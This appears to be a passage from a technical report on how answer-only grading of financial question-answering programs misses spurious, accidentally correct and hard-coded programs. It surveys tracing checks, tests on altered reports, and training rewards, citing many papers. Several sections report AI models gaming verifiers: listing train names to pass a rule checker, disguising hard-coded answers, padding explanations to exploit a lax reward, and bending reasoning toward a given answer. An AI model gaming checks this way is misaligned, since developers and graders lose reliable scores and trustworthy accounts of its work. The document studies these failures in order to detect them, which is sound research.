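The sample doesn't have to be huge. If a check finds no cases among n programs, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 1,000 passing programs would put the limit at about 0.3%. Dong and colleagues have already accepted 5,190 programs for training, and finding none in those would put it at about 0.06%. If 1% of them were hard-coded, there would be about 52 to find.

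A rate below 0.3% when the model can't see the answer would largely justify checking only the answer, at least for grading finished models on questions like FinQA's, though auditors would still want to know where the numbers came from. A rate of several percent would mean that published scores count programs that do no calculation as correct, and would strengthen the case for filtering training examples by source as well as by answer.

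## Whether a program built only from reported numbers can still be right by accident

If that experiment found no hard-coded answers and no invented operands, every program that passed would take its numbers from the report and return the expected answer. Such a program is usually correct, but it may still have used the wrong method, because different calculations with the numbers on one page can give the same result.

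Anyone who relies only on a tracing check and an answer check assumes that programs rarely reach the right answer by accident. *Adversarial TableQA* (2018) objected to a similar assumption three years before FinQA. It argued that the answer alone is too weak a basis for scoring or training, because a program can reach it from the wrong cells, and proposed that annotators also record which cells the right program uses.

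### A price that stayed the same

The clearest financial example is the FinQA question about the total value of a company's non-vested shares, where the model left out the price of $42, which was the same in both years:

```
reference program:  (713 × 42 − 762 × 42) / (762 × 42)  =  −6.43%
model's program:    (713 − 762) / 762                   =  −6.43%
```

The share price is the same in both years, so it cancels out and the model's answer is exactly right. Both numbers in its program are in the table. A tighter tolerance can't help because the answer doesn't differ from the correct one. If the shares had been worth $45 each in 2010, their total value would have risen by 0.25%, but the program would still have reported a fall of 6.43%.

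FinQA's program accuracy, which Chen and colleagues designed to compare methods, might miss this too. If the scorer gives both 42s the same symbol, the reference program becomes (cb − ab) / ab, which simplifies to the model's program, (c − a) / a. A role check is more likely to catch the error, because the question is about value and the model's operands are share counts.

A program that skips a step still gets the right answer when the step makes no difference, which happens fairly often in finance. The NumTrace benchmark by Zhu and colleagues includes 60 questions about the combined shareholdings of an investment manager and its affiliates. In 24 of them, no affiliate has any holdings that count in the quarter in question, so a program that leaves out the affiliates gets the right total.

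Using the wrong total can also go unnoticed. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say how significant one segment of Caterpillar was. It divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both totals, so a tracing check would pass either calculation. The answer check catches this mistake because Caterpillar's two totals differ, but it would miss the same mistake at a company where they were equal.

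### Answers that the report already prints

The Apple income statement that Hall and colleagues use as an example also covers fiscal 2024. It lists $31,370 million for research and development, $26,097 million for selling and administrative costs, and $57,467 million for total operating expenses. A program can add the first two figures or copy the third. Both pass, and a sensible analyst would copy the total. Copying is a problem only when testing whether the model can do the calculation, so Hall and colleagues hid the 2025 total.

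A program can be right by accident when it copies a number that equals the answer but stands for something else. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, give an example from an Olympic medal table. The question is how many nations won more than ten silver medals, and the answer is five. The correct program counts the rows. A spurious program looks up Japan's rank, which is also five. Because that rank is in the table, the program passes both the tracing check and the answer check.

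Financial pages contain many small whole numbers. One TAT-QA question asks how many kinds of expense were below $100 million in 2018, and the answer is 2. If the page has a footnote numbered 2, a program could get the right answer by copying that number instead of counting the expenses.

*HiTab* (2021), the dataset of tables with nested headings, describes this as one of two common patterns among spurious programs. The other occurs in questions about the largest or smallest item. A program searches the wrong block of rows for the largest number but still finds the right cell, because the same number is the largest in both blocks.

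### How many programs match by chance

Some matches happen by chance, unlike the earlier examples, where there was a reason for the match, such as a constant price. A rough calculation shows how many chance matches to expect.

A page with 30 different numbers allows 2,610 one-step programs that use two of them. Subtraction and division each give 30 × 29 = 870 programs, because order matters. Addition and multiplication each give half as many, 435. A second step can combine each result with any of the 30 numbers in six ways: add them, multiply them, subtract either one from the other, or divide either one by the other. That makes 2,610 × 30 × 6 = 469,800 two-step programs.

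Now suppose the results spread evenly over eight powers of ten, so that as many fall between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Ignore plus and minus signs, and count a result as a match if it is within 0.5% of the expected answer:

```
share of programs that match  =  log10(1.005 / 0.995) / 8  =  0.000543

one step:     2,610 × 0.000543  =  about 1.4 matches
two steps:  469,800 × 0.000543  =  about 255 matches
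```

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Many of the two-step programs do the same calculation in a different order, so there are fewer than 255 distinct ones. Real results also bunch together. Dividing one year's figure by the previous year's usually gives a number close to 1, so an answer near 1 will have more accidental matches than this calculation gives, and an answer of 48,312 will probably have fewer.

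The tolerance makes a large difference. Guan and colleagues counted a FinQA or TAT-QA answer as correct if it was within 1% or one unit of the reference value, while the Program of Thoughts paper allowed 0.1% on FinQA. Under the same assumptions, the expected numbers of accidental matches are:

| Allowed difference | One-step programs | Two-step programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 510 |
| 0.5% | 1.4 | 255 |
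| 0.1% | 0.28 | 51 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 5 |

Rounding limits how far a developer can tighten the tolerance. The correct program for the fall in the value of the non-vested shares returns 6.43%. If a dataset stores the answer as 6.4%, the relative difference is almost 0.5%, so a tolerance of 0.1% would reject the correct program. FinQA often stores five or six digits, so it allows a much stricter comparison than a dataset that stores two.

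### A model that cannot see the answer

A model that can't see the expected answer may not find one of these 255 programs, because it has to choose a program without knowing which ones match. Under the assumptions above, a program picked at random has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of matching, whether it has one step or two. Questions with only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, are the main exception.

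Models don't pick programs at random, so an accidentally correct answer is more likely to come from a near miss, where the model understands most of the question and makes one mistake that doesn't change the answer. For FinQANet, which could use only reported numbers and permitted constants, such accidents made up at most about one in 26 correct answers, though this estimate could leave out cases like the non-vested shares, where the price cancels out.

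NumTrace gives a more recent count. Zhu and colleagues found 374 claims in which an agent had copied or calculated a number correctly but given it the wrong meaning, and for which there was a reference value to compare. The number equaled the reference value in 37 of them:

| Agent | Right number with the wrong meaning | Equal to the reference value anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 5 |
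| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 213 | 30 |

The answer check therefore catches about 90% of these errors. It misses 37, which is under 1% of the 4,369 claims that Zhu and colleagues scored. Most of the 37 are about executives' deferred pay and have the wrong period. Some may not be errors, because an expert's review suggested that the automatic scorer is wrong about one time in five when it marks a number's meaning as incorrect. These claims come from written reports, not programs, but they suggest that accidental matches are uncommon in strong current agents.

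*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar result, though its questions aren't financial. It examined 24 responses that contained a reasoning error but ended in the correct answer. In eight, the model had corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for the answer. So even when the working contains a mistake, a correct answer is usually not luck.

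This reply seems mostly right for grading a finished model that gets one try per question, since a few accidental matches would hardly change a score of 75%. But it depends on the model being unable to choose a program because its result matches the expected answer, and in training, something other than the model often selects programs on that basis.

### When the filter picks the accidents

Suppose a model can't solve a particular question, but each attempt has a 2% chance of matching the correct answer by accident. Five attempts have a 10% chance of producing at least one match, and 64 have a 73% chance. If a developer samples many programs and uses the known answer to keep only those that match, every program kept for this question is spurious, even though the model never saw the answer.

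How much this matters depends on how often the attempts match by accident. In Dong and colleagues' second round, the student recovered 979 questions in 7,065 attempts. By the rough calculation above, that many random one-step programs would produce about four matches, so random guessing can't explain much of the recovery. Near misses could explain more of it, but nobody has counted them.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions to competition math problems from several Llama and Qwen models step by step, looking for correct answers with flawed reasoning. Sampling more solutions and choosing the best with a reward model did not reduce these false positives. The score most vulnerable to them was pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. Dong and colleagues'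 second round works the same way, with N equal to five.

Wang and colleagues also asked language models to find the flawed solutions, and even GPT-4o did poorly, so having a model of that generation check the remaining solutions would not have cleaned up the data. They argue that this limits what a model can learn from its own correct answers.

If a developer shows a model the answer, the model can also aim for it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and asked for reasoning that a student might have used to reach it. The models often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. In one case, a model correctly got 18 and then changed the calculation to give 36. In another, it correctly got 10 and then subtracted something for no reason to reach 4.

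The FinQA question about Citigroup's loans, which has a mistaken stored answer of 0.97656, shows how this could happen with reported numbers. A model given this answer might first calculate (2.5 − 1.6) / 1.6 = 0.5625, which doesn't match, and then try 2.5 / 1.6 / 1.6, which does. Both figures are in the report, so this program passes the tracing check as well as the answer check.

### Searching for programs from a known answer

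Derivations like TAT-QA's are expensive to write, so Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *UniRPG*, tested whether a model could learn to write programs without them. They had software search for programs to train on, using only the questions, the reports and the expected answers.

Their programs take numbers and phrases from the table or the text by position, and the only constants are 0, 1 and 100. Every program therefore passes a tracing check by design. To make training examples, Zhou and colleagues wrote a small library of templates. The templates for arithmetic include these:

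| Template | Example from TAT-QA |
|---|---|
| Difference between two numbers | 1,264 − 1,626 = −362 |
| Average of two or three numbers | (166 + 178) / 2 = 172 |
| Difference between two averages | (166 + 178) / 2 − (57 + 44) / 2 = 121.5 |
| Rate of change | (44.1 − 56.7) / 56.7 = −22.22% |

Some templates add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, and others combine three numbers in two steps. Software fills the templates with numbers from the report and keeps the programs that return the expected answer. It found at least one program for 89% of the training questions and about eight per question on average.

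One question asks how much a company's basic earnings per share changed between 2018 and 2019. The answer is 0.06. The search finds two programs:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Change from 2018 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic earnings per share | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Diluted earnings per share | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Diluted earnings per share also count shares that the company may have to issue later, so the two rows are usually close. The program that uses the diluted row is spurious. The mistake would show one year earlier, when basic earnings per share rose by 0.25 and diluted earnings per share by 0.24.

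Some of the extra programs are sound. The first example in the table of templates asks for the change in an opening balance from 2018 to 2019. The 2019 opening balance, 1,264, also appears in the report as the closing balance for 2018. A program that reads the closing balance instead is still sound, because one year's closing balance is normally the next year's opening balance. So the average of eight programs overstates the number of spurious ones.

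Zhou and colleagues trained on all the matching programs instead of trying to pick out the correct one. They weighted each program by 1 divided by the number of matching programs with the same operations. If the search finds four subtractions and one division for a question, each subtraction gets a weight of 1/4 and the division gets a weight of 1. This stops a common type of program from dominating training just because it has more ways to match.

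The weights don't depend on which program is right. The two programs for earnings per share are both subtractions, so each gets 1/2. In the case with four subtractions, if one of them is correct and the division reaches the right answer by accident, the division gets four times the weight of the correct program.

Even so, the method worked well. The larger of the two models got 66.1% exact match on TAT-QA's test questions, compared with 67.1% when it trained on programs built from the derivations. The gap was wider for the smaller model, which got 61.5% compared with 64.4%. Removing the weights lowered the score on the development questions by about two points, averaged over the two models. When Zhou and colleagues varied how many matching programs they used per question, the score rose at first, then stayed fairly level, and was highest at ten.

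A likely reason is that accidents don't repeat. Across thousands of questions about a change between two years, the correct program subtracts one year's number from the other's in the row that the question names. The spurious programs use a different wrong row each time, so the model has little to learn from them. The model could still learn from a systematic accident. For example, if diluted earnings nearly always gave the same answer as basic earnings, it could learn to use either row.

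Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) found a much larger loss of accuracy in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, which studied DROP, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their search found an average of 5.1 solutions per question. A model trained on all of them got 55.4% of the numerical questions right. A model trained only on the solution it found most likely, when it was confident enough, got 69.1%. Choosing the solution from which a second model could best reconstruct the question raised this to 70.0%. The second model does something like a role check, since it favors solutions that fit the wording of the question.

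The TAT-QA scores also measure answers, so they don't show how often the trained model's own programs are spurious. *HiTab* measured this against handwritten correct programs for 150 questions. Its programs select blocks of table cells by their headings, so their operands come from the table. An initial search of 15,000 random programs per question found about six that gave the right answer. *HiTab* then trained models in three ways, using only the answers. Between 19% and 39% of the programs were spurious, depending on the method.

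For comparison, they also trained models with annotations of the headings, cells and operations behind each answer. In the search, a program now had to agree with at least two of these three annotations as well as give the right answer, which cut the average from about six programs per question to two. The share of spurious programs fell with all three methods:

| Training method | Spurious, answers only | Spurious, with annotations | Test accuracy, answers only | Test accuracy, with annotations |
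|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 22.7% | 10.3% | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| REINFORCE | 39.3% | 23.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| MAPO | 19.0% | 10.7% | 40.7% | 44.3% |

These small models from 2021 got fewer than half of the questions right, so the rates are probably far too high for a current model. But the rates come from programs that a tracing check would pass. With REINFORCE, the annotations removed more than a third of the spurious programs, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly have noticed the improvement.

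Annotations of this kind take a lot of work to produce, and FinQA is unusual in having them for every question. An easier way to find answers that are right by accident is to run the program on different numbers, as Lee and colleagues do with other tables, because two methods that give the same answer on one table will often give different answers on another.

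## Whether re-running a program on an altered report exposes what tracing misses

An altered-report test means changing one or more figures in the report, rerunning the same program and checking the new output. Analysts do much the same when they change an assumption in a spreadsheet. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) grade agents partly on whether this works in the spreadsheets they build. For example, one labeled cell should set all the dates in a financial model, so that an analyst can postpone a planned deal by changing it. The agents often built timelines that fit only one period.

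A program that reads its figures from table cells can run again on the altered report. Changing the report does not affect literals, the numbers typed into a program's code, but software can replace each one with the figure now in the cell or sentence that the tracing check matched it to. Permitted constants stay as they are.

The test distinguishes the two programs for the FinQA question about non-vested shares. When the 2010 share price in the report is changed from $42 to $45, the reference program returns +0.25%, while the model's program, which left out the price, still returns −6.43%.

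Subtracting one formula from the other shows when they agree:

```
reference − model  =  (713 / 762) × (2010 price / 2009 price − 1)
```

This is zero only if the two prices are equal, so changing only one price exposes the spurious program, but raising both to $45 would not.

The test can wrongly flag the correct program if its figures are typed in. The literal 42 appears in several places in the program and in two cells of the table, so the tracing check can't match each literal to a year. If the software assigns all of them to 2010, it changes them all to 45, the program returns −6.43% again, and a correct program looks spurious. The test is more reliable when programs fetch their numbers by row and year.

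### With and without a reference program

Without a reference program, nobody knows what the new answer should be, so re-running the program shows only whether its output depends on the report, which is enough to catch a hard-coded answer. If a reference program is available, the software can run both programs on the same altered figures and check whether their answers still match.

The table shows both versions applied to Garmin's change in vested shares, with the 2006 total raised from 9,413 to 10,413. The tracing check allows the constants 4 and 100.

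| Program | Original output | New output | Tracing check | Output changes? | Agrees with reference program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,413 / 20.01 − 8,249 / 9.48 | −399.73 | −349.76 | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Returns −399.73 | −399.73 | −399.73 | Fail | No | No |
| (9,413 − 9,413) − 4 × 100 | −400 | −400 | Pass | No | No |
| 9,413 − 9,812.73 | −399.73 | 600.27 | Fail | Yes | No |

The disguised hard-coded answer in the third row passes the tracing check, but the altered-report test detects it even without a reference program. The last program's output changes with the report, so only the tracing check or a reference program reveals that somebody chose 9,812.73 to produce the answer. A developer without reference programs therefore needs both checks.

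Even without a reference program, a developer can learn more by choosing which figures to change. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* that a controlled change to the input should have a predictable effect on the output. They give the example of a table about the album *Breakfast in America*, released in March 1979. The claim that the album came out at the end of 1979 is false, but it should become true if the date in the table is changed to December, and deleting the row on musical genre should make no difference. They tested a RoBERTa model, a kind of language model common before chatbots, and found that it often did not use the relevant rows and relied instead on what it had learned in training.

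FinQA's annotators marked the facts that each question needs, so a similar test is possible. If they marked the share price and changing one year's price leaves the output the same, the program is worth checking. It might still be correct, because a program can sometimes use a printed total instead of the figures that add up to it.

Changing figures that should not affect the answer is useful too. *V-FiLLM* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, alters only cells that are not used to calculate the answer, so the expected answer stays the same. It empties some cells, overwrites others with values such as a trillion or the word "ERROR", and swaps digits for similar-looking characters, as a bad scan might. It then asks the model the same question again, but the method also works on a finished program. In the TAT-QA question on basic earnings per share, raising the 2019 diluted figure from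 0.52 to 0.60 makes the spurious program return 0.14, while the correct one still returns 0.06.

This kind of test has already caught hard-coding in logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfied the original checker. Helff and colleagues then renamed every train and car and checked the same output again. Only a real rule passes this second check, because a list still uses the old names. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced none. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a general rule by naming cars instead of trains, and the renaming caught that as well.

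### Invented tables, four images and a vote

The altered-report test comes from research on translating questions into programs, where spurious programs are an old problem. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) uses questions about Wikipedia tables. One table lists an athlete's races, and the question is where the athlete last finished first. The answer is Thailand. A spurious program instead picks the first-place finish with the longest time, which was also in Thailand.

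For each question, their software found about 25,000 small programs that gave the right answer. To sort these programs, the researchers made 30 invented tables by redrawing the cells in each column, keeping sorted columns sorted. In one invented table, the last first place is in China and the slowest is in Germany, so the two programs no longer give the same answer. The software grouped programs that gave the same results on all 30 tables, then picked the five tables that best distinguished the groups. Crowd workers answered the question on those five, and the software discarded every program whose answers differed from theirs.

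Using a handwritten correct program to supply the five answers removed 98.3% of spurious programs. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable. They eliminated every program for 11.3% of questions and the correct ones for 9%. On the remaining questions, they removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. Allowing one disagreement in five cut the share of questions that lost every program to 3%, but it also cut the share of spurious programs removed to 78%.

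One test is almost useless when the answer is yes or no, because a random program is right half the time. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, trained a model to turn sentences like "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" into programs that check them against a picture. Their dataset pairs each sentence with four pictures, so they rewarded a program only if it was right on all four, which lowers the chance of a lucky pass from 1/2 to 1/16. Their best model was right on all four pictures for 67.4% of the development sentences, compared with 11.2% when they rewarded each picture separately. Even with the stricter reward, training failed without the other techniques they added to help the model find correct programs.

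In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) used the same dataset but compared programs instead of re-running them. The model earned extra reward when the programs for two sentences handled a shared phrase, such as "a yellow object above a black object", in the same way. They also redesigned the programming language so that a phrase could have the same translation in every sentence. The two changes raised the share of sentences judged correctly for all four pictures from 61.3% to 71.0% on the public test. Most of the gain came from the new language, which reached 69.6% without the extra reward. For financial reports, this suggests that the way a program names rows and years may matter as much as the check that follows.

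Lee and colleagues tested programs without needing new answers. They took all the programs that produced a question's known answer, ran them on data from other questions, treated the most common result each time as correct, and discarded programs that differed from it too often. This relies on correct programs giving the same results and spurious ones giving different wrong results. For Wikipedia tables, they first had to replace the column names in each program with names from the new table.

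The gains were small. On the picture dataset, the share of sentences the model got right on all four pictures rose from 74.0% to 75.2%, and accuracy on the Wikipedia tables rose from 44.5% to 44.8%. In 30 hand-labeled examples, 99.5% of the discarded programs were spurious, but the vote caught only 40% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold caught 82% with almost the same precision, yet the trained model did worse, perhaps because the filter discarded too many good programs early in training. Voting also works poorly with few candidates. If a search finds only the basic and diluted programs for the earnings question, the vote is tied.

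### How many altered reports are enough

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how well running database queries on different data exposes wrong ones. For each question, they made about 94 slightly wrong versions of the correct query by changing a constant, a column or a comparison, or by dropping a clause. On a single database, 5% of these versions gave the same result as the correct query. With 1,000 random databases, less than 1% still matched it on every one, and most of those were either equivalent to the correct query or made from a supposedly correct query that was itself faulty. Adding databases beyond about 600 brought no improvement. They then kept only the few databases that distinguished the wrong versions from the correct query, so that later tests would run quickly.

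Financial arithmetic should need far fewer altered reports. Two different formulas usually give the same answer only at particular values, such as when two prices are equal, so randomly changing every figure once will make most pairs of formulas disagree. Questions about which year was higher, or whether one figure exceeds another, need more altered reports because they have so few possible answers. A developer could still write slightly wrong versions of FinQA's reference program, by swapping in a neighboring year or dropping a factor such as the price, and keep the altered reports on which their answers differ from the reference program's.

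*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how often programs fail when the numbers change. It collected 912 requests for help from Excel forums, and annotators changed the data in each spreadsheet twice. A model wrote one program per request, and that program ran on all three versions. GPT-4o scored 18.35% with partial credit, but only 15.02% of its programs were right on all versions. If every request had exactly three versions, a program that worked on only one or two of them earned one third or two thirds of a point, so the gap implies that between 5% and 10% of the programs were in this group.

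That doesn't make them all spurious. The annotators chose awkward cases, such as empty cells that should contain zero, and Excel experts' scores also dropped, from 71.33% to 62.00% on a sample of 50 requests. A program that reads the right cells but crashes on a blank one is fragile, which is a different fault from using the wrong method.

### Tests at the limits of a loan covenant

In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers trained small models to translate loan covenants into formulas. A covenant is a financial condition that a borrower must meet, such as keeping total debt to no more than 3.0 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). Each formula has a fixed list of parameters: one for each reported figure, one for the reporting date, and a yes-or-no value for each condition that changes a limit. The lender fills in new figures each quarter, and the solver Z3, which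 VeriFin also uses, works out whether the borrower complies and how far it is from the limit.

Because the figures are parameters, the model can't write in the answer for a particular quarter. The only numbers it has to type are the limits and dates in the contract. Those limits also supply the correct answers for the tests. For the covenant above, Z3 fixes the ratio at three values:

| Debt / EBITDA | Correct result | Formula with ≤ 3.0 | Formula with < 3.0 | Formula with ≤ 3.5 |
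|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | Can comply | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3.00 | Can comply | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3.06 | Breach | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Z3 repeats the tests for every date and condition that changes the limit. During training, a formula's reward is zero if it can't run or doesn't use the required parameters. Otherwise, the reward is 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of tests the formula passes, so the two faulty formulas in the table would each receive about 0.77.

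The final model, with seven billion parameters, correctly answered 94.8% of questions about 143 covenants from borrowers it had not seen in training. When Hall and Eiers replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether each formula matched the covenant, accuracy was 91.4%. Both versions improved equally for the first 250 training steps, and then the one with the judge stalled. The remaining mistakes were small, such as a slightly wrong limit, which a reader can easily miss but a test at the limit would catch.

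Changing the figures also exposes errors in models that answer directly without writing a formula. One such model, with 70 billion parameters, was right 94.6% of the time when earnings could fall 20% before a breach, but only 52.2% of the time when the borrower was slightly past a limit. The trained model's formulas scored between 94.6% and 94.9% whether the borrower had plenty of room before a breach, very little, or none.

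One earlier training run accepted any list of parameters, and 48 of its 143 formulas left out the reporting date, while another seven could not run. Accuracy was 58.4% with the required parameters and 91.3% when the scoring allowed for missing ones, so many of the formulas were usable except for the missing parameters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parameter check, because this run also used more training clauses and left the date free during the tests.

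Across three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer on every test certificate (a set of reported figures for one date), but Z3 proved that 50 of them, about one in eight, gave a different answer from the reference formula on other certificates. Of those 50, 47 applied a covenant before it took effect, which the tests missed because no test certificate had a date that early. When Hall and Eiers tried random figures, dates and conditions on 71 formulas that Z3 had proved wrong, 1,000 certificates per formula exposed all but two. Altered financial reports could miss errors in the same way. For example, if profit rises in every altered report, a program that drops the minus sign from a fall in profit will pass every test.

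Hall and Eiers acknowledge that passing the limit tests doesn't show that a formula uses the right financial items. A larger model reads each covenant and lists the items and limits to test, so if it misreads "senior debt" as "total debt", the tests will probably reward a formula that makes the same mistake. As a remedy, similar to Lee and colleagues' vote, they have two separately trained models write the formula and use Z3 to try to prove the two versions equivalent. Two runs of the same model agreed on 132 of the 143 covenants. Accuracy was 98.4% on those and 38.4% on the other 11, which would go to an analyst. Models from different families agreed on fewer covenants, 78–79%, but correctly answered at least 99.9% of the questions about the covenants they agreed on.

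### Reports that no longer add up

Figures in financial statements depend on one another, so changing one can make the report inconsistent. *FinRule-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on accounting rules, gives an example of a balance sheet that balances with assets of 42,448 but not with 42,449.

A total that no longer matches its rows doesn't affect programs that never use it, but it can make two correct programs disagree if only one of them uses it. In the FinQA question on Intel's investments, the reference program uses the printed total, while another correct program adds up the rows. If the test raises one row from 14,001 to 15,001 but leaves the printed total alone, the reference program returns 57.0% and the other returns 54.9%. The test would reject 54.9%, even though it is the right answer for a consistent report.

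The software that alters the report should therefore recalculate the totals after every change. For recent filings, it can take most of the sums from the machine-readable tags, but for FinQA's older reports somebody would have to work out which rows add up to each total.

Multiplying figures by a common factor avoids some of this work. If every dollar amount rises by 10%, all the sums still hold, but percentages don't change, so the non-vested shares program still matches by accident. Multiplying only one year's column by 1.1 works better. The sums within each year still hold, and the two programs for the non-vested shares now return different answers, 13.2% for the reference program and 2.9% for the spurious one. But this method is poor at catching programs that read the wrong row. The basic and diluted earnings programs would return 0.113 and 0.112, which both round to 0.11.

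Repeated figures cause similar errors. A sound program can take the 1,264 in one TAT-QA report from either the closing or the opening balance, so the test has to change both. It can't change every matching number, because the two $42 share prices are separate facts and have to vary independently. Deciding whether two equal numbers represent the same fact takes the kind of information a role check uses.

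The surrounding text matters less if the test only re-runs an existing program, because software has to update a sentence only if one of the program's numbers came from it. If a developer instead tests the model by asking it to write a new program for the altered report, a sentence that still gives the old growth rate could mislead the model.

### Where the new answer comes from

Most FinQA questions state no limit that could supply a new answer, so the easiest way to get one is to run the reference program on the altered report. TAT-QA's derivations can be used the same way once software has matched their numbers to cells. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) includes a fixed program for each type of question, which calculates the correct answer on both the original database and an altered one.

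Testing a program on an altered report is only reliable if the program that supplies the expected answer is correct. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to search for small databases on which a model's query and the human-written reference query give different results. Under this test, the accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. But when the queries disagreed, the reference was often wrong. For a question about the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level, all ten systems wrote queries that differed from the reference, which contained a mistake that had made no difference on the original data.

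Some of FinQA's reference programs are also faulty. For the question on Citigroup's loans, a test on altered reports would still reject correct programs, as the answer check already does. But the test could help find reference programs that give the right answer only by accident. If programs from several good models match the reference program's answer on the original report but not on altered ones, a person should check the reference program.

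Sometimes the question is unclear. Lee and colleagues give "There are 2 black blocks" as a case where their vote failed by choosing "at least 2" over "exactly 2". Goldman and colleagues, working with the same dataset, list the opposite choice among their model's errors. Financial questions have similar ambiguities. If an analyst asks for the change in revenue and revenue rose, a program that returns the signed difference and one that returns only its size give the same answer. On an altered report where revenue falls, their answers differ, and someone has to decide which one the analyst meant.

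## What happens when the check becomes part of the training reward

So far the checks have been run on programs from models that were not trained to pass them. A developer who wants fewer hard-coded answers could also reward the model for passing during training. This would make every kind of passing program more common, including any that pass for a bad reason, so a check that works well in an audit may stop working once models are trained to pass it. Developers disagree about whether to take that risk, and how.

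### A reward for tagging the right cells

Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write prose answers to questions about tables. In one version, the model had to tag each cell it used by writing out the cell's content and column name. The position reward was the number of cells both tagged and needed, divided by the number tagged or needed, a ratio called intersection over union.

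The position reward counted only when the answer was right:

```
reward = answer × (1 + 0.2 × position reward)
```

Here the answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The Garmin question needs two cells from the table, 20.01 and 9.48, so the rewards would be:

| Cells tagged | Position reward | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.01 and 9.48 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
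| 20.01, 9.48 and 7.28 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 20.01 only | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Ten cells, including both | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Tagging extra cells lowers the reward. Lei and colleagues multiplied the tagging score by the answer score so that a model earns nothing for tagging the right cells if its answer is wrong. If they had added the scores, it could have earned a large reward in that case.

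The position reward barely changed accuracy. Accuracy rose from 80.35% to 80.95% on WikiTableQuestions and from 81.38% to 81.60% on HiTab, but fell from 79.62% to 79.47% on TAT-QA. (The paper's text reports a gain of about 0.6 points on TAT-QA, but its table shows a drop.) Lei and colleagues left the position reward out of their main runs, including the one on FinQA.

TAT-QA may be a poor fit for this reward because many of its figures are in paragraphs, which have no cells to tag. Lei and colleagues had language models mark the cells they used. Among the responses that gave any evidence, the marked evidence actually came from the table in 73% of those for TAT-QA, compared with more than 98% for the other two datasets.

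The reward can't ensure that the answer is "directly derived" from the tagged cells, as Lei and colleagues write that it does, because it compares the tags with a list of cells and separately compares the answer with the expected answer. A model could tag 20.01 and 9.48, recall −399.73 from memory and still receive the full reward of 1.20. When a model writes a program, software can trace the output back to the cells, but Lei and colleagues' model didn't write code for these questions, which they list as a limitation.

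### A check that could not see padding

Accuracy alone can't show whether a reward for evidence improves the model's use of evidence or only its score. Researchers need to know the true quality of every response, which is very hard to determine in finance. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) instead used access-control rules, where software can calculate the true quality.

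The rules allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, the tool requested and any earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can list all the smallest sets of features that settle a decision. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by citing features, and its true score was high if it cited the features that mattered and few others.

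Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of the model on the true score and on several faulty checks. One faulty check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize unnecessary ones. Another measured how many of the necessary features the model had cited, and a third tested only whether the model had named the right decision.

| Reward used in training | Final score on that reward | True score |
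|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 0.731 |
| True score, mean of two runs | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| How many necessary features are cited? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

When the reward included a check that explanations cited enough features, the model learned to pad them. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The reward was nearly perfect while the explanations got worse, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

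The reward for the right decision failed differently. The model nearly always named the right decision, so in 137 of 150 training steps its attempts at each question all scored the same and it had nothing to learn from. Financial questions are harder, so this would happen more slowly, but it would still happen on the easy ones.

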